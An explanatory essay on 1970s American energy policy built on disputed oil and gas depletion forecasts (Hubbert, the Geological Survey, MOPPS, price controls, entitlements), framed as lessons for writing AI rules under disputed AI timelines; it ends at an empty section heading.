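# Lessons for AI Regulation from Energy Policy Made on Disputed Resource Forecasts

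## What a disputed forecast is and how to judge a rule built on one

A disputed forecast is a prediction on which competent people disagree at the time a government must decide whether to act on it. The fullest record of what can follow comes from energy policy in the 1970s, when the United States passed laws to control fuel prices, restrict some uses of oil and gas, subsidise substitutes and stockpile crude oil. Much of the case for those laws rested on depletion forecasts, which predicted when output of a resource such as oil, gas or uranium would peak or run short. Most of the forecasts proved badly wrong. Some of the laws were worth having anyway, but others kept costing money long after the predicted shortage failed to arrive. The difference between them matters again now because experts disagree by decades about when very powerful artificial intelligence will exist, and governments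 have to decide what rules to write in the meantime.

### The two oil shocks

In the autumn of 1973 Americans used about 17.5 million barrels of oil a day and imported some 6.5 million of them, according to an article published that winter in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. That October, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Arab oil exporters stopped selling to the United States and began to cut their output. Corbett, in *Oil Shock of 1973-74*, puts the price of a barrel at $2.90 before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974. The exporters ended the embargo in March 1974, but the price stayed high. American producers could not fill the gap because they had no spare capacity and their output had been falling since 1970. Twenty years later, Douglas Bohi and Joel Darmstadter argued in Resources that American price and allocation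 controls did far more harm than the Arab cutbacks.

The second shock began with strikes in Iran's oil fields in late 1978. By January 1979 the revolution there had taken 4.8 million barrels a day off the market, about 7 percent of world production, though other producers made up part of the loss. The price rose from $13 a barrel in mid-1979 to $34 in mid-1980, according to Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets*. Much of the rise came from panic buying. Buyers expected the revolution to spread and demand to keep growing, so they filled their tanks, which more than doubled the actual shortage. Graefe, in *Oil Shock of 1978-79*, likewise suspects that hoarding mattered more than the lost Iranian oil. High prices and a recession then cut world demand by about 10 percent between 1979 and 1983, while producers outside OPEC, the exporters' cartel, added 5.6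 million barrels a day by 1985, and in 1986 oil sold for $12 a barrel.

Both oil shocks were interruptions in supply, which a political settlement or a new supplier can end, whereas depletion of the oil fields would be permanent. Drivers queuing at filling stations couldn't see the difference, and many people mistook the interruptions for depletion. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, recalls that in 1977–79 many opinion makers told the public that the world was running out of energy. Two teams of specialists rejected that view in 1979. One of them, led by the economist Hans Landsberg, held that energy would stay abundant at prices not much more than double those of the day.

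Governments needed forecasts partly because mines, refineries and power stations take years to build and decades to pay off, so anyone who orders one has to make assumptions about future demand and prices. After 1973 forecasters put enormous effort into such projections, often with the year 2000 as the end-point. But forecasts also helped politicians win support. An article in Resources from about two years after the 1973 oil embargo observed how hard it had become to persuade people to accept inconvenience now to avoid something worse later, and a rising or falling line on a chart makes the later harm look definite. In November 1973 President Richard Nixon launched Project Independence, which was to make the country self-sufficient in energy by 1980, but oil imports were higher that year than in 1973. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), one of whom was working in Washington when the project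 was launched, reproduce its graph of a smooth path to zero oil imports in *What Can History Teach Us?* and report that it had little or no analysis behind it.

Better analysis did not settle the arguments either. Craig and colleagues also reprint a survey in which nearly 200 energy experts graded the decade's main studies. Experts who favoured economic growth and nuclear power gave Amory Lovins's plan for an economy run on efficiency and renewable energy an E for analytical quality, while experts more worried about the environment gave it an A−. A minister who asked which study to trust would have got different answers from different experts.

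### Why "years of supply left" is not a countdown

Much of the alarm came from dividing proved reserves by yearly use, which gives a number of years that looks like the time left until the oil is gone. Proved reserves are the oil that companies have already found and can extract profitably at present prices and with present methods. They are much smaller than the resource, which is all the oil (or gas, or uranium) in the ground that people might one day extract, whether or not anyone has found it.

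The ratio of proved oil reserves to annual production does not show how many years of oil are left. *Does the world have enough oil to meet our future needs?*, from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, calls the ratio "often cited, but misleading". At the end of 2014, US producers held 39.9 billion barrels of proved reserves and had pumped 3.2 billion that year, a ratio of about twelve and a half years. EIA data show that they pumped 40.7 billion barrels over the next ten years, more than their entire 2014 reserves, yet they ended 2024 with 46.0 billion barrels of proved reserves. They had added about 46.7 billion by finding new fields, extending old ones and revising their estimates.

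Reserve estimates can be revised up or down because reserves include only oil that is profitable to extract. When fuel prices fell in 2015, producers lowered their reserve estimates, according to EIA. Downward revisions that year removed 4.5 billion barrels that were still in the ground, compared with the 3.4 billion barrels that wells produced.

The ratio of oil reserves to annual production is closer to a measure of how far ahead companies find it worth looking than of when oil will run out. Proving a barrel costs money for drilling and testing, so companies have little reason to prove oil that nobody will sell for thirty years. They treat reserves roughly as a grocer treats milk, keeping a week's supply in the shop because more will come. Visualizing Energy's *Is the reserve-to-production ratio for fossil fuels a meaningful indicator?* reports that the American ratio fell from more than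 40 years in the early twentieth century to about 10 in the 1960s and has mostly stayed near that level since.

The lower half of the fraction moves too. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter warned, in an address that Today in Science History reprints, that if world oil use kept growing by 5 percent a year it could consume all the world's proved reserves by the end of the 1980s. As arithmetic this was reasonable. If R is the ratio in years and use grows at a yearly rate g, the stock lasts

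ln(1 + gR) ÷ ln(1 + g) years,

so a thirty-year supply lasts only about nineteen years at 5 percent growth. But the sum holds reserves fixed and lets use climb, and in the event use fell for several years after 1979 while reserves grew. The world's proved oil reserves went from 683 billion barrels in 1980 to 1,732 billion in 2020, on the industry figures in Gapminder's *Known Reserves of Oil and Gas*.

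That world series deserves less trust than the American one. State companies own about 90 percent of the world's reserves and publish little about their methods. From the 1980s, OPEC based its members' production quotas partly on the reserves they reported, which gave them a reason to report more. Current counts differ widely as a result. Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves* (2025) implies about 49 years of supply at the 2025 rate of output, while Rystad Energy's *Discovered, recoverable oil resources increased by 5 billion barrels despite production growth* puts the figure at 14. The failure of the countdown also doesn't show that oil is endless. Rystad expects new conventional projects to replace less than 30 percent of what the world pumps over the next five years, and although companies have always replaced the reserves they used, they could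 one day fail to. The ratio doesn't help predict whether that will happen, since it stayed near ten in the United States through good decades and bad.

### Four questions for any measure

People now urge AI rules based on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as replacing the best human AI researchers. Short timelines put this at about 2030 or sooner, and long timelines at around 2040 or later. People who hold short timelines tend to want governments to act now, for example by requiring safety tests before a company releases its most capable models, or by preparing powers to halt dangerous work. Many who hold long timelines reply that rules written today will be designed for the wrong technology and be hard to repeal. Legislators have to vote even though they cannot settle this dispute, just as members of Congress in 1977 could not settle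 how much gas lay under Texas.

It would be a mistake to judge such a vote afterwards only by whether the forecast came true. A sensible law can rest on a bad forecast. A forecast can also fail because people heeded it, a possibility that Craig and colleagues count as a kind of success. Four questions do better:

1. Did the measure pay when the forecast failed?
2. Would it have paid had the forecast held?
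3. What did it cost to undo?
4. Did it have a second justification that did not depend on the forecast?

There is a precedent for asking the first two questions separately. In 2001 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed two decades of federal energy research. The National Academies' *Framework for the Study* explains that the committee counted "realized" benefits, from technologies that were ready and cost-effective under current conditions, separately from "options" benefits, from technologies that worked but would be cost-effective only if, say, fuel prices rose. The committee also compared each technology with the next best alternative on the market. This comparison changes many conclusions, because expensive oil would have pushed people to save fuel without any law.

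The third question concerns lock-in, which is whatever makes a measure hard to undo, such as plants already built, long contracts, or groups that profit from it. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works for a power station. The owner spends heavily on construction and makes a profit only after earning that money back over many years, so closing the plant early forfeits both the unrecovered capital and the expected profit. The owner therefore has good reason to lobby against closure, as do the owners of the pipelines that serve the plant. Seto and colleagues stress that lock-in is neutral, since it protects good arrangements as firmly as bad ones. The difficulty of undoing a measure therefore counts against it only when somebody has reason to undo it.

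The fourth question calls for some suspicion, because supporters of a law can nearly always find a second reason for it once the first has failed. A fair test is whether a government would have adopted the measure, at the same cost, for the second reason alone.

A robust measure has benefits that exceed its costs whether or not the forecast comes true. A costly legacy is a measure whose benefits exceed its costs only if the forecast comes true, and that keeps costing money or blocking better choices after the forecast proves wrong.

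Suppose some meteorologists warn a town to expect a devastating tornado within ten years, while others think the chance is close to zero. A family there can insure its house for $1,500 a year or build a concrete bunker for $60,000 (both figures are invented). If no tornado comes, ten years of insurance will have cost $15,000, but the policy will also have covered fire, theft and burst pipes. Families in towns with no tornado warning buy the same policy, which is decent evidence that it is worth buying without any forecast. The family can also cancel it easily. Without a tornado, the bunker is useful only as a storeroom, which nobody would have paid $60,000 for, and filling it in costs more money. A public bunker would also be harder to close, because the firm with the maintenance contract would campaign to keep it open.

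So the insurance is robust, and the bunker risks becoming a costly legacy. But the bunker does better on the second question. If the tornado comes, the insurance pays to rebuild the house but doesn't protect the people inside it, whereas the bunker may save their lives. If the family values that protection at $2 million, the bunker is worth building once the chance of a tornado passes 3 percent. A neighbour who believes the alarmed meteorologists should therefore build one, and a neighbour who believes the others should not, but both should insure. Ten calm years would not show that building the bunker was foolish, because the neighbour who built it could not have known the years would be calm.

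A cheaper course between the two is to pay an engineer a few hundred dollars to survey the garden and draw up plans, so that digging could start as soon as the evidence became stronger. The family might never use the plans, but being able to act later still has value, which economists call option value. That value depends on how much warning the family gets. The plans would help if the meteorologists came to agree a year ahead, but not if the first clear sign was the funnel cloud.

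## 1956–1980: Oil and gas depletion forecasts, the disputes over them and their errors

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell's research company in Houston, told a meeting of oilmen in San Antonio that American oil output would peak within about fifteen years. It peaked in 1970. By 1977 his view of oil had become a premise of federal energy policy. Output kept falling until 2008, then rose and passed the 1970 peak in 2018.

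### Hubbert's curve

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from two undisputed points. Output of a fuel that the earth does not replace begins and ends at zero, and the area under the curve of yearly output cannot exceed the amount in the ground. The more of that amount producers have already extracted, the fewer ways there are to draw the rest of the curve. Hubbert estimated that US crude oil output would total 150 billion barrels, of which producers had extracted 52.5 billion by January 1956. That left 97.5 billion barrels to fit under a curve that was still rising, so by his estimate output had to start falling in about 1965.

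He drew those curves by hand. Only later, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out, did he base them on a formula, the logistic curve that the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst had worked out for populations. Cumulative output Q in year t is

Q(t) = Qmax ÷ (1 + exp(−k(t − tm)))

where Qmax is the total that producers will ever extract, k is the yearly growth rate in the early days and tm is the year of the peak. Yearly output is then k × Q × (1 − Q/Qmax). While little of the oil has gone, the bracket is close to one and output grows like compound interest. As the oil goes the bracket shrinks, and output peaks when half the total is gone. Solving for the peak year gives

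tm = t + ln(Qmax/Q − 1) ÷ k.

Producers pumped 2.42 billion barrels in 1955, which implies a k of about 0.07. With a total of 150 billion barrels the formula puts the peak in 1965. With 200 billion it gives 1971, and Hubbert's hand-drawn version gave 1970. (A k of 0.06, the figure in Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory*, gives 1966 and 1973.)

An extra 50 billion barrels, which Hubbert compared to eight more fields the size of East Texas, delays the peak by only five or six years. Half of the extra oil comes out after the peak. The other 25 billion barrels would last about seven years at the 3.5 billion a year that the larger curve reaches, but producers would have started using them before 1965, so the delay is shorter than that. The strength of the method was that Hubbert could underestimate the total, which was very hard to estimate, by a quarter and still get the date nearly right.

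*M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* reports that annual US oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, somewhat above the roughly 3 billion Hubbert expected. Output fell to 1.8 billion in 2008. By then companies had learned to extract oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock with pressurized fluid, methods that drew partly on federally funded research. Output reached 4.0 billion barrels in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019. By Deming's figures, the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all by 2021, 39 billion more than Hubbert's upper estimate of total production, and was still producing.

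Deming concludes that the method never had any predictive value, because Hubbert conceded from the start that output could peak more than once. Hubbert's own paper included the example of Illinois, where output peaked early in the century, declined for 25 years, and then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940, after prospectors had started using the seismograph. Hubbert even expected a third cycle there, yet his national curve had only one peak.

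Deming's verdict seems too harsh. Hubbert wrote that better recovery methods were unlikely to shift the date of the American oil peak if they came within ten or fifteen years, and they didn't shift it. His total counted only oil that producers could extract with the methods of the 1950s. A forecast based on such a total can be good for a decade or two but useless over half a century. One correct forecast is also weak evidence for a general law, and his other two were wrong. He expected American natural gas production to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year, also around 1970, but according to the magazine Washington Monthly the country was using 19 trillion in 1980. He expected world oil production to peak around 2000, but it was still growing in 2018.

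### The Geological Survey's higher estimates

Hubbert's main opponents worked at the US Geological Survey, the federal government's geology agency. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists the rival totals. In July 1962 Vincent McKelvey, a senior geologist there, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that a colleague's estimate of 590 billion barrels was conservative. It assumed that only half the oil in the ground would be recovered, he argued, and drillers might one day recover 75 to 85 percent. That reasoning implied a total between 885 billion and a trillion barrels. A 1963 Survey estimate was 650 billion.

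The colleague, A. D. Zapp, had assumed that each further foot of exploratory drilling would find about as much oil as the average foot so far. Hubbert thought this was plainly wrong because the biggest fields are the easiest to find, so drillers find them first. McKelvey's case rested on a broader argument he had made in 1959, that human ingenuity could enlarge the supply of usable materials to an extent nobody could predict. He argued that Malthus, the English economist who in 1798 expected population to outrun food, had underestimated this ingenuity.

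Production to 2021, plus the 46 billion barrels of proved reserves that producers held at the end of 2024, comes to at least 285 billion barrels. That is above Hubbert's ceiling of 200 billion and about half the Survey's 590 billion. The closest figure so far is the 300 billion barrels that the Interior Department called reasonable in 1956.

The Survey did worse on timing. Putting its 590 billion barrels into Hubbert's formula moves the peak to about 1989. McKelvey and his colleagues did not forecast a peak date, but a planner who trusted their total had no reason to expect output to start falling in 1970. The fall greatly improved Hubbert's reputation, and Priest (2014) writes in *Hubbert's peak* that he had become a prophet by the mid-1970s. McKelvey had become the Survey's director in 1971.

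### The 1977 gas study and McKelvey's removal

The dispute over natural gas was fiercer because a vote in Congress depended on it. Federal law held down the price of gas sold across state lines, and in 1977 Congress was debating whether to lift price controls on newly discovered gas. Decontrol would end the shortage if there was plenty of gas that drillers would go after at a higher price, but it would only enrich the companies that owned the remaining gas if little was left. President Carter, who had favoured decontrol of new gas before his election, now opposed it, and his officials took the view that the gas was nearly gone. Washington Monthly reports that the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, said in 1977 that gas should be considered "gone".

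Early that year the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, had set up a task force to estimate how much oil and gas would come to market at different prices. Christian Knudsen, a chemical engineer, led the resulting Market Oriented Program Planning Study (MOPPS). The fullest account is in *Killing the Messenger* by Bartlett, who in 1978 was an aide to the Republican congressman Jack Kemp. Knudsen's team found that gas would be abundant at $2.50 to $3.00 per thousand cubic feet, compared with the controlled price of $1.45. Drilling below 15,000 feet, where there had been little exploration, would become profitable at around $2.50.

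The agency then moved Knudsen to another job and ordered a second study, which found less gas, and a third, which found less still. It released all three in June 1977, after the press had learned of the story. Knudsen later testified under oath that he had been told the real reason for his transfer was that his results conflicted with conventional wisdom and agreed with the industry's estimates. But even the lowest of the three studies undercut the administration, showing 465 trillion cubic feet available at $3.00, about twice the proved reserves of 216 trillion. The three teams disagreed about how strongly supply responded to price, though all found that it did respond.

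In a speech in Boston in July 1977, McKelvey spoke of 60,000 to 80,000 trillion cubic feet of gas dissolved in hot, pressurised brine under the Gulf Coast, many times the country's fossil fuel reserves. In September the interior secretary, Cecil Andrus, announced that he was replacing McKelvey as director of the Survey. According to Bartlett, no administration had previously removed a director of the Survey, which had had nine in 99 years.

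The administration explained McKelvey's forced resignation by saying he was a poor administrator. Bartlett replies that almost everyone who had worked with him disagreed. The timing, and what had just happened to Knudsen, make a political motive likely, but nobody has produced a document that proves it. Deming accepts the political reading and quotes an article in *Science* that called the resignation "tantamount to a firing". Hubbert was delighted, and wrote to a friend that McKelvey had been caught out in misinformation. A few years later, the journalist Donovan (1981) found in *Blackouts* that officials had repeatedly presented guesses as facts and tried to suppress awkward studies, during the Carter years and into the next administration.

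Whatever the motive, McKelvey and Knudsen were right that there was more gas than the administration estimated. In 1978 Congress partly freed gas prices, and two years later Washington Monthly described a glut. Its account of MOPPS needs some care, because it is a polemic that gets both men's names wrong and relies on an unnamed observer for the claim that officials made numbers up. It does record that Knudsen claimed at least 500 trillion cubic feet, while the administration claimed 237 trillion with little more to come. At the 1980 rate of use, 237 trillion would have been gone by about 1993. Instead, around 2000, American companies built some 150,000 megawatts of new power stations in five years, almost all of them gas-fired.

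The optimistic forecasts were also too high. Gas from brine never became a major source. Washington Monthly wrote that the United States could double its gas use within the decade, but by 1986 the country was using less gas than in 1980.

### Three warnings of the 1970s

*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about long-run trends, was the most ambitious of the decade's forecasts. It used a computer model that represented the whole world as a set of reservoirs, with flows between them for population, industry, food, pollution and resources. Craig and colleagues call these bucket models. Growth in population and industry drains a bucket of resources of fixed size. Technology can slow the draining but can't add to the bucket, so collapse is inevitable in the model. According to Deming, the model's collapse comes early in the twenty-first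 century.

That date is too vague for anyone to say the forecast has failed, but its mechanism has already failed for oil, since the world's proved reserves grew for decades while people kept burning it. When critics at the time changed the model so that people could invent things and substitute one material for another, it no longer tended to collapse. The economist William Stanley Jevons had made the same mistake in 1865, when he forecast that Britain would decline as its coal ran down and did not foresee oil.

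In April 1977, Central Intelligence Agency analysts finished a classified study predicting that world oil demand would exceed production capacity by 1985, partly because the Soviet Union would switch from exporting oil to importing it. Officials saw that the study supported President Carter's energy plan, so they declassified most of it and publicized it heavily. Critics accused the CIA of tailoring its conclusions, but Craig and colleagues report that its analysts were stunned and had not known how their work would be used. In 1985, exporters had more oil than they could sell. The price crashed the following year, and the Soviet Union kept exporting oil until it broke up.

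The Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies published another international study a month after the CIA's. Its members wanted to start a discussion about adjusting gradually over many years, but the newspapers reported looming shortages. Carter never cited the study.

In his televised address of 18 April 1977, Carter warned about proved reserves and said that world oil output could probably keep rising for only another six or eight years. A *New York Times* columnist quoted by Deming observed that month that it was new for the government to base its policy on Hubbert's thesis. World output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018.

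Output did stop rising for a while, even earlier than Carter had said it would, because demand fell after the second oil shock and exporters cut production they could not sell. The falling price in 1983 showed that oil was not running short, though anyone who checked only the production figures might have thought Carter had been right.

### The studies of 1979 and the audits

In 1979, two teams denied that the world was running out of energy. Sam Schurr led one at Resources for the Future (RFF), and Hans Landsberg led the other, a group of economists funded by the Ford Foundation. Both teams expected energy to become more expensive. The RFF team judged that the world had enough oil and gas for growing use for at least a decade, at costs not much higher than at the time. The Ford group assumed in its internal discussions that the real price of oil would double by 2000. Both told the government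 to stop controlling prices and to prepare for sudden interruptions in supply.

The RFF and Ford studies have aged well as warnings about policy. Their forecasts of energy use were among the best of the period but still much too high. Joskow compared them with actual use. RFF forecast that Americans would use 114 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) in 2000, and Ford forecast about 120. Americans used just under 100. The forecasts were 15 to 20 percent too high, but much of the total was already there in 1976. RFF and Ford expected use to grow by 40 to 45 quads from that year, and it grew by 25, so they overstated the growth by 60 to 80 percent. RFF had also given a range of 100 to 140 quads, and actual use fell just below it.

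Other forecasters did far worse. Craig and colleagues took a Department of Energy chart summarising dozens of forecasts from the 1970s and marked on it how much energy Americans actually used in 2000, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The table compares some of the forecasts that they and Joskow examined with the outcome. Craig's figures are converted to quads.

| Forecast | Year made | US energy use in 2000 (quads) |
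|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, middle projection | 1963 | 134 |
| Last official forecast before the oil embargo | 1972 | 190 |
| Revision by one of the same forecasters | 1975 | 163 |
| Lovins, "soft path" | 1976 | close to the actual figure |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economic model | 1979 | 159 |
| Resources for the Future (Schurr) | 1979 | 114 |
| Ford Foundation (Landsberg) | 1979 | 120 |
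| Actual use | | 98–99 |

Shorter-term forecasts were also wrong. In *Energy in Retrospect*, Weinberg (1990), a nuclear physicist who had spent decades in energy planning, recalls that in the early 1970s most forecasters expected the United States to use about 115 quads of energy in 1985. In 1986 it used 74, the same as in 1973. He adds that analysts had a rule of thumb that the number of quads matched the last two digits of the year. The federal government's ten-year projections from 1975 overstated energy consumption by about 25 percent, according to Bohi and Darmstadter's article in *Resources*.

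Amory Lovins is the exception in the table, and people often cite him as having got it right. He set out to show that a low-energy future was possible, and his total for energy use in 2000 was almost exact. He was right that demand could stay low, which few established forecasters believed, but wrong about what would replace oil and gas. In his scenario renewable sources supplied 26 percent of energy and oil and gas another 26 percent, while the actual shares were 7 and 63 percent. He also had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was rising by 1.7 percent a year. His figure for 1985, which Weinberg gives as 90 quads, was well above the 74 quads used in 1986.

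A forecast of total energy use can also be right because two errors cancel. RFF's 1963 forecast for 1980 was about right only because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and slower after 1973. Landsberg, its lead author, later wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing".

### Why the forecasts ran so high

One cause was that the models greatly underestimated how much people would cut their energy use when prices rose. Once fuel became expensive, people drove smaller cars and firms replaced wasteful boilers. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage by which people cut their use when the price rises by 1 percent. They estimate it from past price rises, but energy prices had been low and steady for so long before 1973 that the records contained almost none. Resources attributes the 25 percent error in the 1975 projections to bad elasticities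 and rules out bad assumptions about economic growth.

Price can't fully explain the errors, though. Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 forecast assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, but was still more than 60 percent too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this kind are accurate for 2000 only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. RFF and Ford expected higher prices than actually occurred, which should have made their forecasts too low.

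The mix of goods and services that the American economy produced was also changing, and Joskow's sector-by-sector review of the RFF forecast shows how much this mattered. RFF assumed that manufacturing would grow faster than the economy as a whole. Its share of national output fell from 22.5 percent in 1978 to 15.8 percent in 2000, and the heaviest users of energy, such as metals and paper, shrank as a share of manufacturing. Industry used 32.6 quads in 2000, against a forecast of 47.4. Transport used 26.7 quads, against a forecast of 15.6, partly because RFF started from a lower count of transport energy than the official one. Americans drove 150 percent more miles, where RFF had expected 38 percent more, and many of them bought large vehicles that the fuel economy rules for cars didn't cover. The errors for industry and transport partly offset each other, so the forecast of total energy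 use was more accurate than the forecasts for these two sectors.

The forecasts also missed changes in technology. RFF expected the energy used for space heating to fall by 10 percent, but it fell by about 23 percent, even though energy was cheaper than RFF had assumed. Neither RFF nor Ford saw any future for natural gas in power stations, but within twenty years nearly all new power stations in America used efficient gas turbines.

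All three stemmed from a habit of treating recent trends as laws. Energy use had risen in step with national income from 1945 to the early 1970s, and forecasters came to think the ratio between them was constant. Weinberg, who admits he was one of these forecasters, notes that they had forgotten the ratio fell between 1920 and 1940. Elaborate models often obscured such assumptions instead of testing them. Craig and colleagues describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, nearly reproduced the results of a multimillion-dollar world energy study from its key inputs, using a hand calculator.

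Weinberg thought engineers had a bias of their own. They believed a few people could decide to build new supply, while changing demand would require persuading millions. New reactors therefore seemed more predictable to them than more efficient refrigerators. But public opposition blocked many of the big plants, while drivers and householders cut their fuel use.

### What the pessimists got right

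The pessimists were right that the old American oil fields were declining, and official forecasters were slow to see it. The same 1975 projections that overstated energy use by 25 percent overstated US oil supply by 35 percent. Hubbert had warned in 1956 of a growing gap between US oil consumption and what US wells could produce, and called it a national problem of primary importance. Net oil imports fell from about 8 million barrels a day in 1979 to 4 million in the mid-1980s, when prices were high, then rose to 10.6 million in 2001.

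Those who warned of depletion were also right that cheap oil could end suddenly. On this point, some of the optimistic official forecasts of the 1960s look worse than anything Carter said. A 1964 federal interagency study suggested that the country might be using its fossil fuels too slowly, and that their value could fall sharply before it used them.

The pessimists were mostly wrong about how long the decline would last. Anyone in 1970 who planned for falling domestic output over the next ten or twenty years would have planned well. But a government that ordered a plant in 1977 to run for forty years was also betting on the price of oil in 2017, which nobody had a method for forecasting. Uranium forecasters made much the same mistake. The optimists' strongest argument, that high prices would bring out new supply and new methods, eventually proved correct, but for American oil this took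 38 years. Meanwhile, households and firms had to pay the prices of the 1970s.

### Shell's scenarios

Some people inside the oil industry had already given up on single forecasts. Since 1965 Shell had relied on its Unified Planning Machine, which projected past performance six years ahead. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, explains that the system could not handle unprecedented events, such as the founding of OPEC in 1960. Two Shell planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, borrowed a different approach from the American futurologist Herman Kahn. They wrote several stories about the future, each consistent with the undeniable facts, and asked managers what they would do in each.

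In June 1971 Wack presented three scenarios to Shell's executives. In the first, demand for oil kept growing without surprises. In the second, producing countries raised taxes and took control of their oil, and demand slowed. In the third, coal and nuclear power eventually overtook oil. The executives did very little. Wack concluded that they had to feel the argument's force as well as understand it, and he and Newland took some of them to a monastery in France for several days intended to frustrate them. The crisis scenario caught their attention. In September 1972 Wack told senior managers to expect a break in the oil market around the time of an OPEC meeting planned for 1975. The break came in October 1973, while Shell's planners were visiting governments to warn them.

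Shell used scenarios but still shared the errors of the time. Its report on the crisis assumed that world oil demand would double by 1985. People who later made a living from the method also did much to build its reputation. Turnbull cites the historian Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that scenarios changed Shell's operations much. From Wack's papers and the British archives, however, Turnbull finds that they influenced both the company and Edward Heath's government. Turnbull also argues that Shell had a motive for warning governments, because it wanted its customers to need less oil. A government desperate for oil might nationalise the companies that supplied it.

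Craig and colleagues judge that the exercise let Shell respond more readily after the embargo, because its managers had already thought about a world in which the exporters set the terms. Wack had the date wrong by two years, but this hardly mattered because none of Shell's preparations depended on it. Weinberg came to a similar view from the government side. After listing his profession's failures, he wrote that energy policies should be "resilient to surprises".

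## 1971–1981: Price controls and fuel allocation

In August 1971 President Nixon froze most American wages and prices for ninety days to try to stop inflation. The order covered oil only because it covered almost everything, and it was not based on a depletion forecast. Most of the other controls had ended by the spring of 1974, but the oil price controls lasted until January 1981, and during that time people found new reasons for keeping them.

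The freeze was popular. Knittel (2013), in *The Political Economy of Gasoline Taxes*, cites a Harris poll from early 1972 in which people said, by 53 to 23 percent, that Nixon's controls did more good than harm. But the freeze caused oil shortages well before the Arab embargo. It fixed the price of heating oil at its low summer level, so refiners gained little by making extra and storing it for winter, and heating oil ran short in the winter of 1972–73. Gasoline ran short the following summer.

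In August 1973 the administration moved to a two-price system. "Old oil" was a property's output up to the amount it had produced in the same month of 1972, and its price ceiling settled at about $5.25 a barrel. Any output beyond the 1972 level was "new oil", which producers could sell at close to the world price. This rewarded new drilling without paying companies more for oil they had already found. In November, a month into the embargo, Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which required the president to control prices and decide who got the oil. *After the EPAA* (O'Donnell and Glassman, 1981) lists the act's nine aims, which included equitable prices, economic efficiency and little interference with the market. Congress knew that some of these aims conflicted and left the president to balance them.

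The program was temporary under the act, but Congress postponed its expiry three times. In 1975 President Ford asked Congress to end the controls. Congress instead passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which cut the average price of American crude from $8.75 a barrel to $7.66 and let it rise again in steps. The 1975 act also contained a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. The president could drop the controls from June 1979 onward, and the power to impose them would lapse on 30 September 1981.

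By 1979 the belief that the oil supply was fixed was helping to keep the controls in place. In May, Bob Eckhardt, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that decontrol would cost consumers a billion dollars a month and "won't produce one additional barrel of oil". Carter's officials had reasoned in much the same way about gas in 1977. According to Geschwind (2017), in *Fueling the American Decline*, however, a majority of the public thought the shortages of 1973–74 were a ploy by the oil companies to raise prices. This belief contradicts Eckhardt's, but it also favours controls, because a higher price would reward the companies for hiding oil.

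### Why interstate gas ran short

Gas price ceilings began earlier, after the Supreme Court ruled in a 1954 case about Phillips Petroleum that federal regulators had to set the price of gas that producers sold to interstate pipelines. The ruling did not cover gas that stayed in the state where it was produced. According to Davis and Kilian's *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market* (2008), regulators did not allow for the rising cost of exploration from the late 1950s, so the search for new gas slowed. Proved gas reserves fell from 18.5 years of production in 1966 to 8.5 in 1977.

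By 1972 buyers inside the producing states were paying well above the federal ceiling on interstate gas prices, so producers preferred to sell to them. The share of new reserves that producers committed to interstate pipelines fell from 67 percent in 1964–69 to 8 percent in 1970–73. The pipelines began cutting off northern factories in 1970, and in the year to August 1977 they delivered about a fifth less gas than they had contracted to supply. *Lessons of the '70s* (2016), an Oil & Gas Journal editorial, points out that gas was meanwhile plentiful within the producing states.

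### How the entitlements program subsidised imports

The two-price system for oil gave a large advantage to any refiner with contracts for old oil, because its competitors were paying about $12 a barrel for imports. In November 1974 the government started the entitlements program to even this out. Hayes, Karayel and colleagues (1978) define an entitlement as the right to process one barrel of old oil. Each refiner received entitlements in proportion to all the crude it processed, so refiners with more old oil than average had to buy entitlements from refiners with less.

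A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose old oil costs $5.25 a barrel, imported oil costs $12, and old oil makes up 60 percent of the national supply. An entitlement is then worth the $6.75 difference, and a refiner receives 0.6 of an entitlement for every barrel it processes, old or imported. Two refiners process 100 barrels each.

| | Refiner with much old oil | Refiner with little old oil |
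|---|---|---|
| Old oil at $5.25 | 80 barrels, $420 | 40 barrels, $210 |
| Imports at $12 | 20 barrels, $240 | 60 barrels, $720 |
| Cost of crude | $660 | $930 |
| Entitlements needed | 80 | 40 |
| Entitlements received | 60 | 60 |
| Trade in entitlements | buys 20 for $135 | sells 20 for $135 |
| Final cost | $795 | $795 |

Both refiners end up paying $7.95 a barrel, as intended. If one of them imports an extra barrel, it pays the foreign seller $12 but receives another 0.6 of an entitlement, worth $4.05, for processing it. The extra barrel therefore costs the refiner $7.95, so it will import oil to make products worth $8, even though the country pays $12 for that oil. American producers bear the cost of the $4.05 subsidy because they have to sell oil worth $12 for $5.25.

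The actual subsidy was smaller, because old oil was well under 60 percent of supply and some of the money went to special grants, notably for small refiners. Arrow and Kalt, in *Why Oil Prices Should Be Decontrolled*, estimate that it averaged $2.35 a barrel over 1975–78. The United States had restricted oil imports by quota from 1959 until 1973. *Resources* notes that the country went from restricting imports to subsidising them within one year, while the government's declared aim was to import no oil.

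### How allocation by past use lengthened the queues

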